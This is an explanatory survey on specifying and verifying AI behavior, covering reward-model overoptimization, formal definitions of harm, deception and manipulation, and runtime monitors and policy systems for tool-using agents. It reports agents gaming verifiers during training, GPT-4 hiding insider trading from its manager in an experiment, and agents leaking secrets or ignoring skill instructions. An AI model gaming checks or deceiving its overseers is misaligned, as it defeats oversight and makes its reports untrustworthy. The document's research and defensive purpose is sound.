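These calculations assume that the system isn't optimized to satisfy the learned predicate. When developers use the predicate as a reward, training favors any output that scores well, including those that score well by mistake. Suppose a language-model judge wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000. If an agent can't do a task and produces 100,000 bad answers during training, the judge accepts about 100 of them, and training makes similar answers more common.

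Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Instead of collecting human judgments throughout, they treated one large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller models, the proxies, to imitate it. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. When they optimized by choosing the best of many answers, the change in the gold score followed the formula

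R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's (it is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions). The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at d = α/β the whole gain is gone.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark from Meta in which agents use simulated phone apps. Its verifier compares each action that changes something with a human-written solution. Details such as an email's ID must match exactly, actions must come in a permitted order, and some must happen within a time window. A language model judges only the parts that can vary, such as the wording of a message. On 450 runs that people had labeled, 99% of the runs this verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model judging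 without the exact checks.

When the researchers used an early version of the verifier as a reward, an agent learned to exploit it on search tasks, where the only action that counts is sending the user an answer. The agent put increasingly complex code in its answers until the judge accepted wrong ones. Adding a check on the answer's style stopped this in later experiments. But the check targets the exploit the researchers had found, and 99% accuracy on one set of runs doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on outputs that training has selected for fooling the judge.

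Models can learn to exploit written checks during training too, as Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compare both kinds of check in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task whose true score can be computed. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action according to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A language model must explain each decision by citing the features responsible for it. Since there are only 124,416 possible situations, a program can work out exactly which features those are. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on rewards from various verifiers and measured its true score on rules it hadn't seen. Before this training, the score was 0.731.

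| Verifier used as the reward | True score after training | Features cited, start → end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | 0.838 | 5.3 → 3.9 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |
| Exact verifier with 15% random errors per feature | 0.678 | 5.8 → 4.3 |
| Checks only that the stated decision is right | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.667 | 6.0 → 7.5 |

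(A second run with the exact verifier reached 0.905.)

The last verifier is easy to exploit, because citing every feature always settles the decision. The model learned to add irrelevant features, and the verifier gave it a score of 0.940 while the true score fell. With the verifier that checked only the decision, the model nearly always stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 training steps every answer got the same reward and the model learned nothing. A 15% random error rate on each of ten features affects about 80% of explanations, since 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80.

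Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier except the language-model judge preferred the worse of two explanations. The rate was 50%, no better than chance, for the verifier that checked only the decision, and 21% for the one that rewarded extra features. The judge had a rate of 9% on a similar test, but they ran that test only after the training runs. Verifiers that scored explanations too high did more damage than those that scored them too low. In ten further training runs with other models and settings, rewarding sufficient features always gave a lower true score than the exact reward, but the loss was at most 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiments. The method for spotting a bad verifier therefore seems more reliable than any estimate of how much harm it will do.

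### Is it circular to check one network with another?

A natural objection to learned predicates is that they only move the specification problem to a second network. If nobody can specify what a pedestrian is, that network doesn't provide a specification either, and a proof that relies on it shows only that the two networks' outputs agree.

The objection is correct about definitions. A proof that a car brakes whenever g reports a stop sign isn't a proof that it brakes at stop signs. But agreement between two networks can be evidence, much as a second medical test is evidence even if neither test defines the disease. The strength of the evidence depends on how well engineers have tested the second network and on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each network misses 1% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, both miss 0.01% of pedestrians. If the training data for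 both lacked wheelchair users, both may miss the same people, and the combined rate could be as high as 1%.

Engineers can make shared errors less likely by giving the second network different training data or a different sensor. When the second network checks recorded drives, it can also use later frames. A clear view of a pedestrian at 10 meters helps it identify the earlier blur at 60 meters, which the car's own detector had to classify immediately.

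The experiment with the language-model judge gives this defense some support. The judge did well on a test against exact scores, and the model trained on its rewards did about as well as one trained with the exact verifier. But this was a single run, and the researchers tested the judge only afterward, so the test didn't predict the result. The judge also only had to identify which features an explanation cited, which leaves much less room for error than deciding whether a reply is toxic or a task is done.

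The defense is weakest when developers also train against the second network, because training then favors outputs that the network misjudges. Arunkumar and colleagues could detect the padded explanations because the exact verifier scored every output without affecting the reward. When there is no exact verifier, developers can reserve a separate model or a group of human reviewers only for testing the trained system.

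## Specifying harm, deception and manipulation

A classifier can judge from a reply's text whether it is toxic, but the text alone doesn't show whether the reply harmed, deceived or manipulated the reader. Harm depends on what would otherwise have happened, which a trace doesn't record. Deception depends on what the speaker believed and intended. Whether influence is manipulative depends partly on which kinds are acceptable, and people disagree about that.

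The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior and cause significant harm (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026, *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*). In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the Act. They also quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it.

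### Harm compared with a default action

With a structural causal model, an analyst can calculate what would have happened under a different action. The model has an equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and background factors outside the model. The analyst keeps the background factors as they were, substitutes the other action and recalculates everything that depends on it.

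*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses this method to distinguish two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

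Their definition compares the actual outcome y with the outcome y* that a chosen default action would have produced:

h = E[max(0, U(y*) − U(y))].

U measures how good an outcome is for the person, and E averages over the background factors that fit what happened. The maximum limits harm to cases in which the person would have been better off under the default. Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it.

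Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. In the model, half of all patients are robust enough to recover untreated, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2, independently of whether they are robust. For 100 patients who receive treatment 2, this gives:

| Patients | Number | Without treatment | With treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, not allergic | 40 | live | live |
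| Robust, allergic | 10 | live | die |
| Not robust, not allergic | 40 | die | live |
| Not robust, allergic | 10 | die | die |

Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4, while treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so software that maximizes survival ranks them equally. Software that maximizes U − λh, where U is survival, h is harm and λ is a positive weight, chooses treatment 1.

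The harm of 0.1 assumes that allergy and robustness are independent. A clinical trial would show only that 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% with it. The harm would be 0 if all the allergic patients would have died anyway, and 0.2 if they would all have survived untreated. A trial of treatment 1 would give the same two survival rates, so the claim that it harms nobody depends on knowing how it works. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that outcome data can't establish harm without a causal model.

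### Harm compared with a default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The person ends up with a utility below the default.
- For some alternative action, taking the actual one *rather than* the alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have led to something worse. The word "caused" follows an earlier definition by Halpern, which lets the analyst change the action while holding some other variables at their actual values.

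This helps with preemption, in which one cause acts before another can. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so a plain comparison with "Alice doesn't steal" gives a harm of zero. The contrastive definition lets the analyst hold fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing. Bob then keeps his clubs if Alice doesn't steal them, so her theft counts as harm. Richens and colleagues get the same result from a second version of their formula, which leaves out the effect of Alice's action on Eve's.

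Beckers and colleagues object that this second version lets an analyst choose which effects to leave out until the answer looks right. Richens and colleagues reply that the contrastive definition has the opposite fault, because an action counts as harmful under it if *any* choice of fixed variables gives that result. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although nothing the officer decided could have saved him.

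### How the baseline decides the verdict

The same causal model and utilities can give different verdicts about harm, depending on which action is taken as the default. Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. He would have been better off with them, but most people would say that she failed to benefit him, not that she harmed him. The harm is zero if the default is to give nothing. If Alice is instead a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the natural default is to hand over the clubs, so her refusal harms him. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a diner who leaves no tip. This harms the waiter if the default is to receive a tip, as in the United States, but not where waiters don't expect one.

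Disputes about AI systems can depend on the same choice. Beckers and colleagues describe a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors but overlooks one patient's operable tumor, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a doctor would probably have found. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are a fair comparison.

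Whether harm is strict also depends on which actions the model includes. In another of their examples, a car finds a stationary vehicle ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but not strictly, since hitting the vehicle would have been worse. Bob claims that he could have swerved around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes "alert Bob" and we accept his claim, the harm is strict. The manufacturer had left that option out because its standard allows drivers ten seconds to react and the crash was eight seconds away.

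A specification that forbids harm therefore needs a baseline for every situation the system may meet. Measures of an agent's side effects need one too. Neither pair of definitions includes a method for choosing a baseline. Both groups of researchers regard this as a strength, because it lets people with different expectations state exactly where they differ. This is reasonable for settling a dispute after the event, but an automated system has to act before anyone has argued about the baseline.

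### Deception, clause by clause

Starace and colleagues report that in a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% gave no formal definition of deception. A definition by Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli formalizes a common philosophical account, in which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one doesn't hold oneself. They use structural causal games, which add agents' decisions and utilities to a causal model. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

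1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S doesn't believe φ.

Belief and intention are both defined in terms of behavior. An agent believes φ if it acts as it would after observing that φ is true, and would act differently after observing that φ is false. It intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to a different policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

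In one example, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S can defend or retreat, and T sees the choice before deciding whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats.

When S is weak, T believes that S is strong, because T holds back as it would against a strong opponent but would attack if it knew S was weak. That belief is false. S intends T to hold back, because if T were certain to do so anyway, a weak S would retreat and get 3 points instead of 2. The third condition also holds. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioral test it has no belief about its type, even though it knows its type.

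Sahbane and colleagues built a shield from this definition. During training, it rejects any policy that deceives T in some possible situation. In two small games, S learned the best honest policy. A cruder method removed S's influence on T during training. This also prevented deception, but S learned nothing useful in the second game because advising T was its only way to score. The shield checks every possible situation in the game, which requires a complete model of both parties, and nobody has one for a language model talking to a person.

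### Reading belief and intention from behavior

For a language model, the test of belief requires changing what the model observes, which is mainly the text in its context, and checking whether its behavior changes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The test may therefore create the belief it is supposed to detect.

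Intention is at least as hard to establish. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a necessary condition for intending an outcome, which can be checked on a causal diagram: the agent's decision must be able to affect the outcome, and the outcome must affect the agent's utility. To apply this condition to a trained language model, someone must first decide what the model's utility is.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a program that flips two coins to show how behavior can mislead. One coin determines whether the program outputs that it will or won't trade on insider information, and the other whether it outputs that it will or won't admit this. A quarter of the time, it outputs that it will trade and won't admit it. This looks like a plan to deceive, but no part of the program selects that output for its effect on anyone.

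Shkolnikov applies this to an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader under pressure, used an insider tip and hid this from its manager. The model's answers were sampled partly at random, so a false answer might not be the one it favored. Shkolnikov proposes comparing the scores the model gives to possible answers before it picks one. Denying a trade that happened protects the trader's gains, while admitting to a trade that never happened gains nothing. If the model favors only the first kind of falsehood, it probably does so partly because misleading the manager is advantageous.

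Shkolnikov's own experiments, on two families of open-weight models, gave mixed results. Some deceptive-looking behavior arose without the mechanism that an observer might infer from it. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a false answer, which is the kind of evidence the intention clause calls for. He adds that a model may merely be carrying out a strategy from its prompt or training data. That bears on whether the model originated the deception, but a specification meant to protect the manager does not need to settle that question.

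Other researchers define deception without reference to intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts any behavior that induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes that serve the system's objectives. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also avoids intention, because the field hasn't settled whether language models have any, but it excludes hallucination, in which a model gets facts wrong by mistake. To tell the two apart, a tester needs evidence of what the model believes, so the definition still depends on belief. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) likewise holds that a deceiver must privately keep an accurate picture of the facts, and it urges caution with mentalistic terms where experiments can't establish this. Interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, sometimes provide the evidence. Where they can't, Song and colleagues regard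 honesty as operationally undefined.

### Why manipulation has no threshold

Teachers, doctors and advertisers all try to influence people, so a specification has to separate manipulation from acceptable influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation along four axes:

| Axis | Question |
|---|---|
| Incentives | Does changing the person help the system reach its objective? |
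| Intent | Does the system choose its behavior for its effect on the person? |
| Covertness | Is the person unaware of the influence? |
| Harm | Does the influence leave the person worse off? |

Incentives are the easiest of the four to formalize. A system that recommends videos, for example, may get more engagement from users whose tastes are predictable, which gives it an incentive to make users' tastes more predictable. A causal diagram shows this as a path from the system's choices through the user's tastes to the system's reward. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses a definition of intent that a system meets if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective, so humanlike thought isn't required.

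The four axes don't set a threshold for manipulation, because each is a matter of degree and nothing determines how to combine them. If manipulation required all four, a companion app that openly pressures lonely users to keep paying wouldn't count, because the pressure isn't covert. If one were enough, an exercise app that succeeds when its users become fitter would count, because it has an incentive to change them. Choosing weights for a combined score would mean deciding how much covert influence is acceptable for how much good.

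Researchers who need a measurement usually pick one part of the concept. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from that user, and measures how far the user's beliefs shift during a conversation. This measure is useful in experiments where the researchers plant the hidden objective themselves, but in ordinary use a large shift could just mean that the user learned something from good advice.

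### Group fairness: exact definitions that conflict

Group fairness, which compares error rates across groups, has been formalized much further than individual fairness, which compares similar people. The exact definitions revealed a conflict that was not obvious from the word "fair".

Suppose a lender's software flags applicants whom it expects to default. There are 100 applicants in each of two groups.

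| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, would default | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, would repay | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flagged applicants who would default | 80% | 80% |
| Share of defaulters flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Share of repayers flagged | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the software catches the same share of defaulters in each. Yet someone who would repay the loan is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

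Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2016 that this is unavoidable. Let p be the share of a group that would default, V the share of flagged applicants who would default, and R the share of defaulters flagged. The share of repayers flagged is then

R · (p / (1 − p)) · ((1 − V) / V).

If R and V are the same in two groups but p differs, the result must also differ, unless the software flags nobody who would repay or nobody who would default. The lender could raise group B's result to 20% by flagging 12 more of its applicants who would repay, but then only half of the flagged applicants in group B would default.

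In the same year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores. They considered three conditions. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of default in either group, defaulters should have the same average score in both groups, and so should repayers. All three can hold only if the groups default at the same rate or the scores predict default perfectly.

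The theorems rule out any specification that demands all of the conditions, but they don't determine which one to give up. They also make it easy to calculate what is lost with each choice. Without the formulas, a lender could promise every kind of fairness and discover the conflict only when rejected applicants complained.

### Behavior documents in prose

Developers of language models mostly describe the behavior they want in long prose documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These contain principles, rules and examples, and developers use them in training, often by having another model judge answers against them. These documents aren't formal specifications, because their sentences have no exact mathematical meaning.

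In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for situations that such documents don't settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. Twelve models answered, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favored each value. The answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. Three judge models also checked the answers from the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, then the only detailed document of this kind that was public.

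| Requests (1,000 of each) | At least one model failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues take unanimous failure as a sign that the document is at fault, since five different answers should include an acceptable one. Their examples support this. For some risky requests with possible research uses, a model must violate either the safety rules by helping or the instruction to "assume best intentions" by refusing. For other requests, the document leaves the answer open. All five models refused to explain how to build a firearm from household items, and only some suggested other means of self-defense, but all five responses complied with the document.

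The statistics are less convincing than the examples. When at least one model failed, all five failed in about 5% of cases for random requests and 6% for high-disagreement ones. Disagreement predicts failures well in general, but it barely changes how often a failure is unanimous. The judges also disagreed on a quarter to a third of answers. For example, o3 accepted a homeschooling curriculum that left out evolution and climate change because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that the omission made it inaccurate. Since the researchers designed the requests to create conflicts, the failure rates don't apply to everyday use. Both companies have since published new versions, so particular conflicts may no longer exist.

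If the principles were formulas, software could check them for such contradictions directly. But someone would first have to define predicates for "best intentions" and "objective point of view", and the judges' disputes suggest that people would struggle to agree on the definitions.

### Useful precision or false precision

Beckers and colleagues defend formalization by arguing that people can't properly debate harm until they make the causal structure explicit. Formalization can also produce limits that engineers can enforce. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with software that narrows an expert's choice to a set of likely answers. Harm occurs when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong when using the software. The user sets a limit, such as one case in 100, and the method looks for settings that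 keep the average harm below it.

Critics can answer that an expected-harm figure doesn't show the choices used to calculate it. A hospital could make treatment 2 look harmless by naming it as the default action, since no action does any harm compared with itself. Even with "no treatment" as the default, the trial data would be consistent with any figure from 0 to 0.2. A regulator who sees only "expected harm: 0.1" would not know which default was used or that the data fit other figures.

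The objection is weaker where the baseline is hard to dispute, as with an expert working alone, and where others can inspect the causal assumptions. It is strong for a general rule such as "never harm the user", because it covers situations with no agreed baseline.

For deception, a partial specification can avoid the difficult concepts. An engineer might require that a coding agent report a test as passed only if the log shows that it passed:

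G(ReportPassed(t) → LogPassed(t)).

Software can check both predicates in this formula. Because the formula doesn't refer to belief or intention, it treats an honest mistake the same as a lie, which is acceptable if the aim is accurate reports. But an agent could satisfy it by reporting the nine tests that passed and omitting the tenth.

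## Specifying open-ended agents and their use of tools

A rule about reporting test results covers a small part of what a coding agent does, and nobody could write formulas for all the rest. The same is true of an agent told to "resolve scheduling conflicts". It might move a meeting, cancel one or negotiate with the attendees by email, and the best choice depends on people and circumstances that nobody could list in full. Engineers therefore write a partial specification, which constrains only some of the agent's behavior. A partial specification made only of prohibitions, such as "never delete an event without approval", is called a negative specification.

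### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines a monitor that observes one run and can only intervene by stopping it. The monitor has to decide from the steps so far, so when it stops a run, it also rules out every possible continuation. It must stop each unacceptable run after a finite number of steps. These two conditions define a safety property, so such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, not liveness properties such as "the agent eventually answers" or hyperproperties such as noninterference.

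Stopping the agent can't enforce some safety properties either. One example is "The agent answers within ten minutes", because stopping it when the time runs out doesn't produce an answer.

A monitor that examines only the next action can also intervene too late. Suppose a warehouse robot moves up to three cells per step and can change its speed by at most one cell per step. It is moving at two cells per step, with five free cells between it and a shelf. If it speeds up to three, it won't hit the shelf in this step, so the monitor allows it. The robot then has two free cells left. It must move at least two cells in the next step and at least one in the step after that, so it hits the shelf whatever the monitor does.

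A shield can avoid this by looking ahead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) compute a shield from a safety formula and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game and find every state from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then permits only actions that keep the system in those states. It would allow the robot to continue at speed two, because it could still stop in time, but not to speed up to three. A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace an unsafe action. The agent can be any neural network, because the guarantee depends on the shield and the model. If the model leaves out a slippery floor, the robot can still hit the shelf.

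### Why doing nothing satisfies a prohibition

An agent that does nothing satisfies every prohibition on its own actions, no matter how many are added. A prohibition on a state of the world, however, may require action, such as opening a valve to keep a tank from overflowing. The proofs in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) guarantee that an agent stays within its task's limits, but not that it finishes the task. Developers therefore have to measure completed tasks as well as violations.

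A contract for an agent can also state which outcomes are acceptable. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives a template with separate clauses for what the agent must do, what it must not do, when it must abstain because evidence is missing, and when it must pass the decision to a person. The template allows a set of acceptable outcomes because an open-ended task rarely has a single right result. An agent that abstains must name the missing evidence. It also must not treat a failed lookup as a negative answer, for example by assuming that a warehouse has no capacity because its database timed out.

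These contracts are only partly formal because trained models grade some clauses. Song presents them as a working method and reports no controlled experiment. Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts* is closer to the assumption-guarantee pairs for vehicle components. According to Song, it combines preconditions, invariants and recovery steps with a probabilistic definition of satisfaction.

### Forbidden actions and permitted actions

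A list of forbidden actions permits everything else. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes an agent that should reply to emails from a certain sender. If the agent reads an email, leaks a password and then replies, it satisfies the specification, which doesn't mention passwords. A list of permitted actions containing only "read" and "reply" would block the leak, even though nobody had foreseen it. Such a list also blocks any new tool a developer connects until someone adds it, whereas a list of forbidden actions would let the agent use the tool immediately.

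A policy that permits only listed actions will block many harmless ones that the list omits. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) tested Progent, a system that turns a policy into permissions for individual tool calls, on 80 harmless runs. Progent blocked at least one call in 47 of them, each time because the list didn't include a safe command, path or argument.

Checking each action separately against either kind of list can't distinguish acceptable combinations of actions from unacceptable ones. In an example from Zhu and Wang, an agent diagnosing a failed software release may select an unreviewed version, record a review, and route users to that version, but it must not route users there without the review. Routing users is the same permitted action whether or not a review came first, so a check that keeps no record of earlier actions must give the same answer in both cases.

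In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose combining four kinds of rule: some actions are always blocked, some are required, some are allowed without asking the user, and the rest need the user's confirmation. They would keep confirmation requests rare because people who receive too many stop reading them.

### Side effects that nobody listed

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to penalize side effects in general, so that designers needn't list each one. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures how much harder it has become to reach other states. It compares the current state s with a baseline state b:

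penalty = (1/N) Σₓ max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x)).

The sum covers all N possible states x, and R runs from 0 for a state that can't be reached to 1 for one that can be reached immediately. Suppose a robot can stand in 10 places in a room with a vase that is either intact or broken, which makes 20 states. For simplicity, let R be 1 for every state the robot can reach at all. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 20. Once it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the 10 states with an intact one, so the penalty is 10/20 = 0.5. Crossing the room without touching the vase has no penalty, because the robot can go back.

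Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation, which uses a set of auxiliary goals instead. It penalizes an action a for changing how well the agent could pursue each goal i:

penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the score the agent could expect on that goal after the action. Because of the absolute value, gains count as well as losses. An agent that obtained an administrator's password would incur a penalty even if it damaged nothing, since the password would help with many goals.

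Both measures need a baseline, as definitions of harm do, and each obvious choice can reward bad behavior.

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent gains by preventing changes that other people make. It might stop someone from eating lunch, because nobody can restore the food. |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent gains by undoing its own work. It might save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, collect the reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without it. |
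| The state if the agent does nothing at this step | Doing nothing may be dangerous in itself. For a car in a bend, the baseline is a crash. |

Calculating either penalty exactly also requires a model of what the agent could still do from each state, and nobody has such a model for a company's files or a person's mailbox. Engineers can instead mark certain tool calls, such as deletions, as irreversible and require approval for them.

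### One policy in three forms

A language-model agent's tool calls form a readable trace that records the name and arguments of each call. Doshi and colleagues give the example of a calendar agent that can list events, update an event and send email. The user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to Bob. There is no attacker, and the agent needs all of these calls to do its job. The agent should have followed a policy of sharing an event's private details only with that event's attendees.

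**A rule on a single call** could require that every email be about some event e and go to a person r who attends it:

G(Send(r, e) → Attends(r, e)).

The email is about the work meeting, which Bob attends, so the rule permits it. A rule could also search the text for sensitive words, but it would have to recognize every way of describing an appointment.

**A finite-trace temporal rule** can take into account what the agent has read. With O for "at some earlier point", it forbids an email to anyone who doesn't attend every event the agent has read about:

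∀r ∀e G(Send(r) → ¬O(Read(e) ∧ ¬Attends(r, e))).

This rule blocks the leak because the agent has read about the appointment, which Bob doesn't attend. But the tool for listing events returns all of them, so once the agent has checked the calendar, it can't email Bob at all, even to tell him the new time.

**An information-flow rule** follows the data itself. Each piece of data carries a label naming the people who may read it, and text derived from several pieces may go only to people whom all the labels allow:

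G(Send(r, text) → r ∈ Readers(text)).

The work meeting's label is {user, Bob}, and the appointment's is {user, clinic}. An email that draws on both has the label {user}, so the rule blocks it. An email that draws only on the work meeting keeps the label {user, Bob} and can go to Bob.

This works only if the software knows what the text was derived from. A language model processes everything in its context together, so the cautious assumption is that its output depends on the whole context. Under that assumption, the information-flow rule blocks the same emails to Bob as the temporal rule. The system can avoid this by hiding the appointment from the model while it writes the email, as Doshi and colleagues suggest. Even then, Bob can infer that something came up at noon. Strict noninterference would forbid that too, so a usable policy needs an explicit exception for the new time.

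Doshi and colleagues' second rule requires the agent to email every attendee after it updates an event. If the information-flow rule blocks the email to Bob, the agent can't satisfy both rules once it has moved the meeting. If a monitor intervenes only at the email, the meeting has already been moved and Bob isn't told. A shield would have to block the move, or hide the appointment first. Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model of such an agent with Alloy, a program that searches all traces up to a fixed length. Alloy found leaks without the policies and none with them, but the team had not yet built an enforcement system for real tools.

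### How policy systems check tool calls

According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), AgentSpec, an early policy language for agents, builds each rule from a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to send an email and the recipient is outside the company, the system might ask the user. AgentSpec applies each rule when the agent proposes the triggering action. Li and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to enforce rules that depend on which file or value an earlier step produced.

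Their own system, VIGIL, enforces the written instructions that come with an agent's "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools. A language model translates the instructions into rules, mostly in standard forms such as absence, precedence and response. VIGIL keeps a trace of each tool call's action, arguments, status and part of its output. Before each call, a constraint solver checks the rules against the trace, and VIGIL blocks the call if it would violate a rule. A rule can use a variable to link two steps. For example, it can require the agent to have validated the same camera-motion estimate it is about to use, so validating some other file doesn't count.

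Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which contained a violation:

| System | Violating runs detected (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL detected 95.8% of violations (its recall), and 89.6% of its alerts were correct (its precision). In a separate study of 216 runs with skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, it raised 44 alerts, and Li and colleagues confirmed 34 as violations. These counts don't show how many violations VIGIL missed. In one confirmed violation, the instructions required the agent to stop if a command-line program was older than a certain version, but the agent carried on after the version check didn't return the required result.

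*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which keeps a graph of which events may have influenced which others. Its rules are written in Datalog, a logic language for databases, and can follow influence through any number of steps. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and a similar definition covers secrets. A rule can then deny any external message that is both tainted and dependent on a secret. A denial overrides a permission, and a default setting covers actions that no rule mentions. In a small test, an agent sent top-secret data to an attacker in all five trials when only its prompt forbade this, and in none with FORGE.

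CaMeL and FIDES are agent designs that control information flow. CaMeL makes a plan from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted data, so text in an email can't add a step to the plan. Planning first works better for tasks that someone can plan in advance than for tasks where each step depends on what the agent has just read. CaMeL also attaches permissions to data to limit which tools may receive it. FIDES labels data by trustworthiness and secrecy, hides some tool results from the model, and forbids consequential actions once the model has read untrusted content.

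Blocking an action can leave an agent stuck. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent this by checking the agent's plan before the agent acts. The agent writes its plan as a set of states and conditional steps, and a program verifier checks that every call meets the tool's preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the policy. In one example, the plan cancels an airline reservation after checking that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours. The verifier rejects the plan because no step checks whether the customer has already flown. A monitor still checks each call during the run, since the agent may depart from its plan. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent sees which steps remain.

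On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria had no policy violations, and its completion rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. The lack of violations is largely due to the design, because the monitor blocks any call that would break the formulas. The higher completion rate is better evidence that the plans help.

### Who ran the comparisons

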